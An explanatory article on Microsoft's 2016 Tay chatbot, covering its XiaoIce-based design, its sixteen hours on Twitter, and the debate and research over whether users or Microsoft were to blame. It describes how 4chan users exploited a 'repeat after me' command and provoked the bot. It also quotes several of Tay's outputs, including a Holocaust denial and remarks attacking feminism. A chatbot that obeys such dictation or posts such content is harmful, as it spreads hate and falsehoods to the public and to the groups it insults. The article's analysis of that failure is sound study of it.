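# "It's Your Fault": Wired's 2016 headline on Microsoft's Tay chatbot and the dispute over who was to blame

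## What Tay was and what it did, 23 to 30 March 2016

Tay was an English-language chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. The company apologised that week. The technology magazine Wired blamed the public in the headline "It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk". Others blamed Microsoft for building Tay badly and releasing it anyway.

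Both answers depend on a claim about how Tay produced its posts. Tay may have copied a user's sentence on request, assembled a post from phrases it had picked up that afternoon, or drawn on text that was in its data before anyone outside Microsoft had written to it. These are different failures, but people often argued about Tay as if only one of them had happened.

### The persona and the data

Microsoft's research division and the team behind the Bing search engine built Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the persona of a 19-year-old American girl. Its Twitter profile described it as an "A.I. fam from the internet that's got zero chill". Microsoft described Tay's purpose in several ways. On its website for Tay, the company mentioned research on "conversational understanding". Kati London, the researcher who led the work, told BuzzFeed News on launch day that Tay was "really designed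 to be entertainment", and a spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that whatever it learned would "inform future products".

OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quotes Tay's About page on what went into the bot. Microsoft had mined and anonymised "relevant public data" and added "AI and editorial developed by a staff including improvisational comedians". "Editorial" here means lines that people wrote for the bot. The company did not name the comedians or its data sources.

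Microsoft also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, but never made clear what that meant. London said Tay would improve "in terms of how she can speak to you", which sounds like personalisation. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported that Tay would track a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status, and that Microsoft might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year. A bot can remember such details about one user without repeating that user's slurs to others, but most later accounts assume that Tay did repeat them.

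### XiaoIce, the system behind it

Microsoft never published how Tay worked. When BuzzFeed News asked, London called it "part of the special sauce". Tay used technology from XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft had launched in China in May 2014. The nearest thing to a technical description of Tay is *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), which describes XiaoIce's design in detail.

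XiaoIce began as a retrieval system that looked up existing replies and did not compose new ones. Its main store holds pairs, each containing a message and the reply it received. The developers took the first pairs from social networks, public forums, bulletin boards and news comments. After the launch they added pairs from XiaoIce's own conversations with users. By May 2018 these numbered more than 30 billion and supplied 70% of its replies. Software removes pairs that contain personal information, "inappropriate content" or spelling mistakes, or that do not suit the persona.

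When a user writes something, XiaoIce searches the store for similar messages, by keyword and by meaning, and retrieves up to 400 of the replies attached to them. A ranking program scores each candidate on how well it fits the user's message, the conversation so far and the persona, and on how closely the stored message resembles the new one. It does not score whether a reply is true. The developers trained the program on examples that people had graded from 0 (likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to keep it going). XiaoIce then picks at random among the candidates above a set score. If none qualifies, or if the user's message contains improper content, it sends a line that staff wrote in advance.

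That describes XiaoIce as of 2018. It was simpler in March 2016, before Microsoft added the neural network that composes new sentences (August 2017) and the module that now judges emotion and persona (July 2018). Nobody outside Microsoft knows how much of the rest Tay shared, and outsiders' guesses differed. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) described "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words", and objected to calling this "learning". The blog Ftrain had Tay copying bits of users' input into a database of stock phrases. The blogger Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, thought a neural network was the most likely design, but that Tay possibly did no learning at all after its release. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft called it a search engine. That would match XiaoIce's design fairly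 well, but nobody has verified the claim.

Microsoft's confidence came from XiaoIce's record, but accounts of how widely XiaoIce was used differ. Microsoft wrote that some 40 million people used it, and Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* repeats that figure. The technology site Ars Technica wrote instead of more than 40 million conversations without a major incident, which looks like a mistake, since Zhou and colleagues count more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015. They also list 20 million active users for that month's version and 150 million for its successor a year later, so 40 million users in early 2016 is plausible.

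### Sixteen hours on Twitter

BuzzFeed News had access to Tay for a week before its release. When the reporter asked whether Tay would kill baby Hitler, Tay replied "Of course", so Hitler was evidently not a forbidden subject.

Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* puts the first tweet, a "Hello World" with an emoji, at 8:14 a.m., apparently Eastern time. Early reviewers found the bot lively and easy to confuse. The Next Web (2016) wrote that Microsoft had mostly caught the tone, and that Tay would tell jokes and stories, play games, comment on photos and read horoscopes on command.

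Around 2 pm Eastern someone posted about Tay on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of exchanges with the bot, many on the board's usual themes, including Hitler. Word spread to 8chan, a similar forum. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas reconstructed the day from tweets and forum threads. He puts the first thread at 11:00, which matches 2 pm Eastern if he was using Pacific time. By his account, 4chan users goaded Tay more or less at random for some hours, with no sign that they knew how it worked.

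Then, at about 16:50 in Thomas's timeline, or nearly 8 pm Eastern time, a Twitter user stumbled on the command "repeat after me", which let anyone make Tay post whatever text they supplied. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/. If these times are right, the command was common knowledge for only about the last four hours of Tay's run. Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code or Microsoft's internal records. His sequence is an inference, and somebody may have found the command earlier without telling the forum.

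Users also amused themselves with Tay's photo game. When someone sent a picture, Tay would circle a face and post a caption over it. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows the game played with a picture of Donald Trump and then with one of Hitler. According to Smerity, the captions came from a small stock. Whether a caption was offensive could depend on the face it was applied to, as with one surviving example, "swagger since before internet was even a thing".

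The Washington Post reported, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that Microsoft's staff spent hours deleting the worst posts. They could not keep up with Tay's output. Most counts put the total above 96,000 tweets, though some give about 93,000. The higher figure averages a hundred a minute over 16 hours, far more than anyone could read before they went out. At about midnight the account signed off with a tweet preserved in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016): "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". People who sent Tay a private message afterwards got automatic replies, including one, found by Inverse, about "visiting the engineers for my annual update".

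Tay came back online a week later, on 30 March. The account began tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. Because the tweets mentioned Tay's own username, they flooded the feeds of its more than 200,000 followers. Tay also posted a few other tweets, including one about smoking cannabis in front of the police. Thomas suspected that someone had hacked the account, but Microsoft said staff had switched Tay on by mistake during testing. They switched it off again and made the account private, and Tay never returned to the public.

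### Three ways to an offensive post

The simplest case is direct repetition. BuzzFeed News reproduces an exchange in which a user tries to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay replies that it is not one to comment on such issues. The user then writes "repeat after me", and Tay posts the remark. This evidence is strong because the command and the result appear next to each other in the same thread. BuzzFeed News found that many of the most glaring posts followed this pattern, and the Washington Post traced many of the worst replies to the same command.

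The origin of the command remains uncertain. Walker (2016), in the magazine Reason, called it "a poorly conceived piece of programming", and a later retrospective in the AI Incident Database treats it as a function built into Tay. Thomas thought the command seemed too blunt to have come from a system trained to chat. He guessed that it was a hand-written rule, probably left over from early development, that testers should have caught and removed. He later found the same command in the rules for ALICE, a much older chatbot. These explanations are plausible, but Microsoft has never confirmed them.

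When people say that the internet taught Tay to be racist, most mean that Tay stored text from one user and later posted all or part of it to someone who hadn't asked for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) asserts that Tay "simply repeated" the trolls at first and soon needed no goading. Know Your Meme likewise reports that Tay raised /pol/'s themes with people who had not mentioned them. The best example comes from Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. A user tweeted to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, but added that he did not really know. Soon afterwards Tay tweeted the same accusation in three words, without expressing any doubt.

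The order of events fits reuse but does not establish it. The accusation was an old one online and could have been in Tay's data from the start, or a user could have prompted the tweet with the "repeat after me" command. Thomas first wrote that text planted through the command entered Tay's vocabulary and came out again in later conversations, but he looked for cases the same day, found none, and withdrew the claim. He did quote the developer of an unrelated chatbot that turned "casually racist" a day or two after activation, and that developer could use the logs to find the one user responsible. So reuse does happen in other bots, and XiaoIce's design, which recycles its own past conversations, makes it plausible for Tay too. But Tay would have had to store, index and reuse new text within a single day, and nobody can show that it did without Microsoft's logs.

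The remaining possibility is that an offensive reply came from material Tay already had. Asked "Did the Holocaust happen?", Tay answered "it was made up". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* records that the answer included an emoji of clapping hands. The user had asked a question and the answer contains none of its words, so this was not a "repeat after me" post.

XiaoIce's method could produce such an answer with no opinion behind it. People online ask whether all sorts of things really happened, and "it was made up" is an ordinary reply when the subject is a rumour or a television plot. If Tay searched stored pairs for a message resembling "Did the Holocaust happen?", it could have chosen that reply because it is short, lively and fits the form of the question. Being false would not lower its score. Tay could then have denied the Holocaust even if none of its stored text mentioned it.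 The reply may also have come from a real denier's stored text, or a user may have supplied it that day. The tweet would look the same in each case, so only the logs could show which happened.

Tay wrote other posts of this kind. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), a reporter told another user that Tay had failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, and Tay replied with a line about Swift and rape. Another reply linked the comedian Ricky Gervais with Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. Thomas, who had blamed the command for nearly everything, accepted the Gervais reply as an exception and attributed it to a sentence pattern that Tay had filled with the wrong names. The Verge, whose report is also in the AI Incident Database, found that Tay contradicted itself. Within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a "cancer"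 and declared "i love feminism now". A system that picks at random among high-scoring replies would contradict itself this way.

Smerity makes the boldest claim that Tay reused old material, writing that it "was toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". He cites one witty reply that duplicates, word for word, a reply somebody had posted a month before, which is good evidence that some of Tay's lines predate the launch. He also claims that most of the posts that drew attention were near-exact repeats of old ones, but he provides no comparable set of matches to support this.

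It is fairly certain that some offensive posts did not come from the "repeat after me" command. It is much less certain where they did come from, and impossible to say how much each of the three mechanisms contributed. The surviving sample adds to the uncertainty, because Thomas noticed that many of the images in the press were screenshots that trolls had shared, and a cropped screenshot can leave out the command.

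### The filters that existed

Tay had some protections, although early reports held that it had none. Microsoft's website stated that the company had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" the public data, and sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity and the like. Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) noted that developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", and correctly reported that Tay "apparently had no such safeguard".

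Ars Technica found that Tay also gave safe, canned replies to questions about certain hot topics, including Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014. When several people asked about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game world, Tay gave them almost the same answer, condemning it and adding that all genders are equal. Thomas read this as a rule that overrode the chat system. The Washington Post suspected that staff had begun editing Tay's tweets during the day. Either way, people at Microsoft could choose a subject and decide what Tay would post about it. They had done so for Garner, but the Holocaust question did not get a prepared answer.

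## Who was blamed in the first week: users or Microsoft

Wired published Davey Alba's article "It's Your Fault" on 25 March 2016, two days after Tay's launch. This section draws on the article's headline, byline and date but not its text, which may or may not support the headline. Headlines about Tay could differ a good deal from the articles under them. Matt Scherer, who wrote about AI regulation, collected Tay headlines for the Future of Life Institute on 27 March and named Wired's and one from CNET as his favourites. He complained that the press had focused on the people who talked to Tay and paid little attention to its designers. But he granted that most of the articles whose headlines he had collected stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the trouble.

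### The case for blaming users

The mirror reading of Tay is the view that its posts reflected the people who talked to it, so those people were to blame. New America later cited the Wired article as an example. Gizmodo's *Here Are the Microsoft Twitter Bot’s Craziest Racist Rants* was blunter, attributing the whole episode to the world being full of terrible people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher at the University of Louisville, argued more cautiously in TechRepublic's *Why Microsoft's Tay AI bot went wrong* that a system designed to learn from its users "will become a reflection of their behavior".

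The strongest argument for blaming users compares China with America. Software has no views about Jews or feminism, and Microsoft had run XiaoIce in China for nearly two years, with millions of users and no comparable scandal. When it offered a similar bot to the American public, the bot turned abusive within a day. The BBC's *Tay* concluded that western audiences react very differently to a chatbot they can influence.

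The argument can also cover posts that nobody prompted that day, because Tay's data came from people's public writing. Snopes called Tay "a Twitter representation of the entire internet". If that is right, even people who never wrote to Tay might share the blame because they had tolerated, passed on or laughed at the kind of talk it picked up, which is probably the best defence of the word "your" in Wired's headline.

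Blaming users was also convenient for Microsoft. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the journalist Madhumita Murgia suggested that the company would want to start a debate about how hateful Twitter's users were. Microsoft's first statement leaned toward blaming users, but the company moved away from that position within two days.

### Microsoft's three statements

Microsoft emailed its first statement to reporters on Thursday 24 March. Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist* prints it in full. The company called Tay a machine learning project, wrote that some of its replies were inappropriate and "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it", and said it was making "some adjustments". The statement contains no apology and doesn't mention an attack or a software fault. It presents the replies as a reflection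 of the users. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, quoted the statement for Fortune without the words about users, so Fortune's readers learned that Microsoft had admitted to inappropriate replies but not whom it held responsible.

eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016) dates the second statement to the same day. In that statement, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The first statement had instead described Tay as picking up the tone of the conversations people were having with it. A bot that hostile people deliberately manipulate is much weaker evidence about the public than one that absorbs ordinary conversation. Microsoft did not explain what it meant by "commenting skills", though the "repeat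 after me" command would fit.

On Friday 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that before the launch the company had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one, and that it took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

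By Friday, Microsoft was blaming both attackers and a defect in its own product. Lee took "full responsibility" for failing to foresee the attack, but not for how Microsoft had built Tay or for the decision to put it on Twitter. He did not identify the vulnerability. He also argued that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that developers have to test AI systems with many people, often in public.

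Other bot makers had heard similar defences and disliked them. In a discussion that Autostraddle published two weeks later, a bot maker who works under the name Thrice Dotted called the appeal to research lazy, saying that nobody needed a bot to find out that the internet contains hate speech. Allison Parrish, a poet and programmer, added that other fields had long ago stopped accepting research as a justification for hurting people.

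"Coordinated" is doubtful too. If Russell Thomas's timeline is right, the word fits the afternoon less well than the last four hours, after 4chan learned of the "repeat after me" command. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later used the milder phrase "small group of American pranksters", quoted in Dazed's *Taylor Swift threatened Microsoft with legal action over racist chatbot*.

### The case for blaming Microsoft

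The design reading is that Tay's posts resulted from Microsoft's choices, so the company was at fault. Caroline Sinders, a researcher who tested and designed chatbot software at another technology company, argued for this view a day before Lee apologised. In *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016), she argued that a bot that people can teach to be racist has a design flaw, whoever does the teaching.

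She began by saying that people test the limits of new machines, much as video-game players run into walls to see what breaks. She did not think this showed that the internet was especially horrible. If such testing is normal, a designer has to plan for it, especially on Twitter, where women had long been harassed. A bot that keeps training on its conversations makes the problem worse, because many racist questions will push it towards racism unless somebody has set limits.

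Sinders noted that Microsoft had set one such limit by preparing answers about Eric Garner, and complained that it had not done so for rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. She seems to have been wrong about Gamergate, since Tay gave near-identical replies about it. If anything, this mistake helps her case, because the more subjects Microsoft had prepared for, the odder it is that it left out the Holocaust.

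The people Tay insulted included the game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Gamergate supporters had harassed for well over a year. Ingram reproduces two tweets Quinn wrote in response. In one, Quinn blamed "content-neutral algorithms", meaning programs that treat all text alike whatever it means. In the other, Quinn wrote that anyone who does not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" during design has failed. By that standard, Microsoft had already failed at the design stage, regardless of how many trolls later targeted Tay.

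Azeem Azhar, a technology entrepreneur who writes a newsletter on AI, told Business Insider that Microsoft could have drawn up a list of banned terms, narrowed the range of Tay's replies, or had people moderate the bot for the first few days, even if that slowed it down. He added that any product manager knows users will push a product to extremes. He pointed to nearly two decades of pranks on internet votes, most recently the campaign to name a British research ship Boaty McBoatface.

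Ingram cited a closer precedent from the year before. Coca-Cola had launched a bot that reposted messages from fans, and Gawker Media had got it to post passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. So a bot that repeated what strangers gave it had already embarrassed a large company in public. This matters because nearly all the criticism of Tay appeared after the event, when critics can make any failure look obvious.

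Samuel Woolley, who studied political bots at the universities of Oxford and Washington, blamed both users and Microsoft. In Business Insider's *What Microsoft's teen chatbot being 'tricked' into racism says about the Internet* (2016), he said that trolls had tricked the bot and that the company should have expected them to try. He attributed Microsoft's failure to carelessness and a hope that people would mostly behave well.

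In the Los Angeles Times article *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online*, Kris Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, said, "I can't believe they didn't see this coming." But he denied that Tay had learned racism. He thought it had most likely repeated things that people had told it, probably more than once. Sinders, in the same article, called Tay a really good example of machine learning and concluded that such a system needs constant maintenance. The two disagreed about how Tay worked, but both blamed Microsoft. Their disagreement matters much less to the design reading than to the mirror reading, because a company has no better excuse for releasing a badly made bot that repeats what users say than for releasing one that learns from them.

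Scherer was fairly lenient toward designers. Rules of politeness vary by situation and culture and change over time, so nobody can write all of them into a system in advance, and limits on what a system learns may keep out good things along with bad. But in his post for the Future of Life Institute, he thought putting most of the blame on the people a system learns from would work worse. It may be impossible to trace where the system picked something up. If thousands of people each contributed a little, holding any one of them liable seems unfair, and some may have taught it by accident or without knowing that it was observing them. A notice asking users not to send Tay racist tweets would hardly have deterred trolls. He expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

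The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave Microsoft more credit than most, praising it for taking responsibility for the mistake. But she wrote in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that the company should have known better, because other bot makers already worked to a higher standard. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran a picture-making Twitter bot, had objected that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make. Bryson replied that Photoshop is a tool for making things, while Tay was something Microsoft had made. If Microsoft had released a kit for building bots and 4% of users had built abusive ones, she argued, people could reasonably condemn those users. Instead, it had built a single bot and encouraged the public to talk to it.

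The "repeat after me" command is a hard case for this argument, because someone who typed a slur and had Tay post it was using Tay as a tool. Still, the slur appeared on Microsoft's account, whereas Adobe does not publish Photoshop users' pictures under its own name.

### How far Tay reflected its users

Nobody counted the people who set out to corrupt Tay, but they were probably a small share of its users. Lee wrote of a "subset" and Smith of a small group. The 4chan thread had 315 replies, while MIT Technology Review reported that Tay had gained more than 50,000 Twitter followers. Santa Clara University objected at the time that many stories describing Tay as a mirror ignored the organised group entirely. The "your" in Wired's headline also includes Zoë Quinn, people who chatted with Tay about music, and people who have never used Twitter.

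Champandard thought Microsoft had been naive, but he also saw Twitter's general atmosphere reflected in Tay's behaviour. He told Popular Science, in *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, that this holds even if such things happen "only 0.05% of the time". The figure was not a measurement, but at that rate 48 of Tay's 96,000 tweets would be offensive, enough for a week of news stories. The screenshots in the press are therefore consistent with a public that behaved well almost all the time. They also show how low the failure rate of such a bot has to be.

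The "repeat after me" command further weakens the view that Tay mirrored its users. If a system blends thousands of conversations, its output may be some guide to the people who took part, but a tweet copied on request shows only what one person typed, however friendly the other users were. Many of the worst tweets were copies of this kind, and Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned from hateful users.

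The view that Tay was a mirror therefore has to rest on the posts that users did not dictate. Some of these may well repeat what people once wrote online. But Tay's line about Taylor Swift and rape did not reflect the reporter who had been teasing Tay about pop music. If the line came from Tay's original data, it came from data that Microsoft had selected and filtered. In the Autostraddle discussion, the bot maker Darius Kazemi imagined a version of Tay that explained how it had learned to write each post. Such explanations would have settled much of this argument on the first day.

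XiaoIce operated under Chinese censorship, which weakens its comparison with Tay. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, quoted by Santa Clara University, suggested that Chinese censors delete forbidden posts and that users restrain themselves because they could lose their accounts. Nobody could have taught XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, because the messages would have been deleted. Bright offered this as an intuition, not a finding, and censors who look for political dissent will not necessarily remove racist abuse.

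If he was even partly right, though, XiaoIce's record does not show that its users were kinder, because somebody else was screening what reached the bot. On Twitter, Microsoft would have to do the screening itself. The company must have known that conditions had changed, since Lee described Tay as a test of whether such a bot would succeed in a "radically different cultural environment".

### Whether the proposed filters would have worked

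Critics complained most often that Microsoft had not given Tay a proper list of banned words. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes one popular list, Kazemi's free program wordfilter, which throws out a draft tweet if any part of it matches an entry. Because it matches parts of words, it also throws out "Pakistan" and "homogenous", which begin with the same letters as common slurs. Kazemi accepted those losses to miss fewer slurs. Schlesinger and colleagues object that a bot that cannot mention Pakistan makes a country and its diaspora invisible.

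A developer can check either the bot's own text or the user's messages in this way. MIT Technology Review suggested checking the user's messages. Tay could have declined to answer any that contained "Holocaust" or "genocide", or replied that it knew nothing about the subject. Some of Tay's best-documented posts would have passed one check and failed the other.

| Tay's post | Check on Tay's own text | Check on the user's message |
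|---|---|---|
| "it was made up", about the Holocaust | Misses it | Stops it, if "Holocaust" is on the list |
| Line about Taylor Swift and rape | Stops it, if "rape" is on the list | Misses it, because the user mentioned only pop music |
| Reply linking Ricky Gervais with Hitler | Stops it, if "Hitler" is on the list | Misses it, because the user asked whether Gervais was an atheist |
| Caption about "swagger" on a photo of Hitler | Misses it | Misses it, because the user sent a picture |

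Using both checks would have stopped three of the four posts. These four became famous, so they can't show what share of all 96,000 the checks would have stopped, and small changes in wording would alter the result. In one widely quoted tweet, Tay called Barack Obama "the monkey we have now" and compared him unfavourably with Hitler. A list containing "Hitler" would have blocked it. Without the comparison, the racist part would have been posted unless Microsoft had been willing to stop Tay mentioning monkeys.

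Rob Dubbin, whose bot Olivia Taters also imitated a teenager, found that it kept producing offensive lines that got past his filter, as Boing Boing (2016) recounts from Sarah Jeong's interviews for Motherboard. Champandard told Popular Science that no finite list of keywords would solve the problem. He thought a list of permitted replies would, but it would remove the randomness that makes a bot interesting. Azhar's idea of narrowing Tay's replies has the same drawback to a lesser degree. Microsoft had built Tay to entertain people, so making it duller would have been a loss, but a minor one compared with what happened.

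In the Autostraddle discussion, Parrish argued that no program will produce harmless language every time. Whether words hurt depends on the intention behind them and where they appear, and a program has little to work with except the words themselves. She did not think this excused Microsoft, and concluded that nobody should release a bot as open-ended as Tay and then leave it to run by itself.

This makes Azhar's suggestion of human moderators the most promising of the three. Dubbin deleted Olivia's worst tweets by hand, which Boing Boing said would have been impossible at the speed Tay tweeted. One person could not have kept up, but at Tay's average of a hundred tweets a minute, 17 people working at once could have, if each needed ten seconds per tweet. Microsoft could have paid for that, with more people for the busy hours, or slowed Tay down. Moderators who saw the question beside the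 answer would have had a good chance of catching the Holocaust reply, and they would presumably have recognised Hitler in a photograph.

On 24 March MIT Technology Review wrote that Microsoft should have prevented Tay from repeating comments. This was the easiest remedy, because it required no moderators or list of blocked words. Without the "repeat after me" command, users could not have dictated many of the worst posts, whatever words they chose.

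## What researchers found about the blame, 2016 to 2019

The people who argued about Tay in March 2016 had only screenshots and a few short statements by Microsoft. The researchers who later studied the case didn't see Tay's code or logs either, so their work cannot settle which mechanism produced which post. They examined how the public and the press explained Tay, and what a developer owes people when it cannot predict how its product will behave.

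### What Twitter users made of Tay

For *Talking to Bots* (2016), communication researchers Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 under hashtags such as #taytweets. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and then compared notes to check each other's readings. They found two broad reactions but did not count how many tweets belonged to either, so their article cannot show which was more common.

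Some users saw Tay as a victim. One asked why Microsoft should apologise, since Tay had only mirrored what people find funny. Another said that it takes a village to raise a child, and that this child's village had been Twitter. Several blamed millennials, although Microsoft had built Tay to talk like one. Like Wired, these users treated Tay as a mirror of the public, but they tended to call its behaviour "our" fault rather than "your" fault.

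Other users saw Tay as a threat. They compared it to the killer machines of the *Terminator* films, or feared that such programs would study human weaknesses to control people.

Neff and Nagy found neither reaction satisfying. People who pitied Tay assumed that technology is neutral until bad users corrupt it, while those who feared Tay assumed that technology was already beyond anyone's control. Both views leave out most of what turns a user's message into a bot's reply, including the choices of the bot's builders. Zoë Quinn's complaint about "content-neutral algorithms" fits neither view. Neff and Nagy also directly rejected the mirror reading, writing that nothing about Tay's abilities justified treating it as an objective picture of society.

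Neff and Nagy proposed thinking about Tay in terms of "symbiotic agency". The idea builds on the psychologist Albert Bandura's "proxy agency", which means getting someone else to act for you because you lack the means or think they will do it better. Neff and Nagy extended this to machines and made it work both ways, so that people act through a technology and the technology shapes what they can do and what they think of doing.

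With the "repeat after me" command, for example, a troll with few followers could use Tay to put a slur in front of a very large audience. The troll chose the words, but Microsoft had supplied the command and the audience. Expectations also affected what Tay posted. Microsoft thought of Tay as entertainment for young people, but many users thought of it as something to test or provoke, and their idea of Tay had as much influence as Microsoft's.

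Neff and Nagy argued that a bot's behaviour does not depend on its code alone, pointing out that similar code had worked well in China as XiaoIce. The code may have differed more than they assumed, but their general point still holds, because Chinese censorship was part of the setting in which XiaoIce worked.

Symbiotic agency is a reasonable description of how users and Microsoft together produced Tay's posts, but it is less useful for deciding who was to blame. Neff and Nagy asked whether the blame belonged to Tay, its programmers, all Twitter users, a few pranksters or Microsoft's executives, and never chose. They said they were not trying to explain how Tay had turned antisocial, yet they concluded that it had "echoed the racism and harassment that was fed into it", which their sample of tweets could not have shown.

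### The burden of care

Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) were more willing to assign blame. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, they argued that developers whose software learns from the public take on a greater burden of care than developers of ordinary software.

Wolf and colleagues begin by contrasting learning software with ordinary software, which stops changing when a company ships it. The developers of ordinary software have tested that same program against a specification, and if a user reports a fault, somebody who understands the code can usually trace it, explain it and fix it. Learning software, meaning any software that changes its program in response to its interactions, keeps changing after release, so the public may be using a different program from the one that passed the tests. Its developers may be unable to explain what it did, and if it runs on a neural network,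 they may not know how to correct it. Even competent developers will have this problem, because it comes with the kind of software they have chosen to build.

Wolf and colleagues concluded that a developer of learning software should expect to be surprised. Peter Lee had apologised for not foreseeing one particular attack, but Microsoft could have known without foreseeing it that Tay might do something nobody had planned for, and should have prepared for that before the launch. Wolf and colleagues adapted a legal maxim to argue that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Even if a company cannot predict what its product will do, it can decide whether to release it and to how many people.

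The burden also depends on who bears the risk. Wolf and colleagues compared Tay with a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that was not learning software. The man who died in the Tesla had chosen to take part in the company's experiment, but the driver of the truck involved had not. Quinn and the others Tay insulted had not chosen to take part in Microsoft's experiment either.

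The paper's writers had been making this case for years, though its title might suggest hindsight. In 2008 they wrote that designers, trainers and anyone who puts a bot on the internet share a duty to avoid harm, and that not knowing how the bot will behave is itself an ethical lapse. In 2011 they called for artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". On users' behavior, Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study in which De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry found that people talking to chatbots tended to be rude and domineering.

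Wolf and colleagues made four demands of developers:

- They should control what the software learns from at first.
- They should work under stronger law, with something like the review boards that vet university research on human subjects. Wolf and colleagues thought such a board would probably have objected to Tay.
- They should be open about what they do not know.
- They should test and filter more than they would for ordinary software, and wait longer before the public meets it.

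They offered the social network Candid as a better model. Its software learned from public conversation how to score users' posts and hold back the hostile ones, without having to publish anything of its own.

Wolf and colleagues also doubted that Microsoft had been watching Tay closely, and called human monitoring during the first 24 hours the professional minimum. They claimed that such monitoring would have kept all of the offensive posts from the public, but that would be true only if somebody had approved every tweet before it went out and had never made a mistake. They had a stronger point when they asked whether Microsoft withdrew Tay because of the tweets or because of the outcry, a question Lee did not answer in his post.

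The weak point in their argument is the assumption that Tay learned, which nobody has shown. If the "repeat after me" command was a hand-written rule, as Russell Thomas guessed, it was ordinary, predictable software, and a tester who typed the command once would have seen what it did. Microsoft would then be at fault for those posts under the usual duty of care, without any special one. The extra duty matters for posts that Tay assembled from what users had told it, if there were any.

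The explanation and the proposed remedy are also in some tension, because more testing in a controlled setting can only help so much if nobody can predict what learning software will do. Lee had made a similar point to argue for testing in public. Wolf and colleagues would answer that experiments need volunteers and limits, which Tay's lacked.

### Whom the press blamed

Matt Scherer had complained in the first week that headlines about Tay focused on its users. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, researchers at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, later tried to measure this. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (2019) analysed 56 news stories from 13 sites, seven in Spanish and six in English. The English sites included The Guardian, The New York Times, The Verge and Wired.

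Three people coded each story, recording whom it held responsible, what it gave as the cause and whom it presented as harmed. They also sorted the stories by "frame", the angle from which a story presents an event, using five frames from earlier research: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. The coders agreed closely, scoring 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

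About half of the stories used responsibility as their main frame, and none used morality or economic consequences. In nearly three in four, the writer tried to identify a culprit. The story counts below are rough conversions from the percentages.

| What the story reported | Share of stories | Approximate number out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users were responsible | 40% | 22 |
| Microsoft was responsible | 17% | 9 or 10 |
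| The cause was an orchestrated attack | A third | 18 or 19 |
| The cause was the interaction between people and Tay's software | 18% | 10 |
| The cause was a failure of Tay's learning code | 14% | 8 |
| Tay had become a mirror of the worst of humanity | 25% | 14 |
| Tay itself was the injured party | 33% | 18 or 19 |
| The injured parties were women and the ethnic or religious groups Tay had insulted | 12% | 7 |

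Stories that blamed users outnumbered stories that blamed Microsoft by more than two to one. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues concluded that the press was inclined to blame users alone. This slightly overstates their figures, because at least 43% of the stories, or about 24, blamed neither users nor Microsoft, and the share is higher if any story blamed both.

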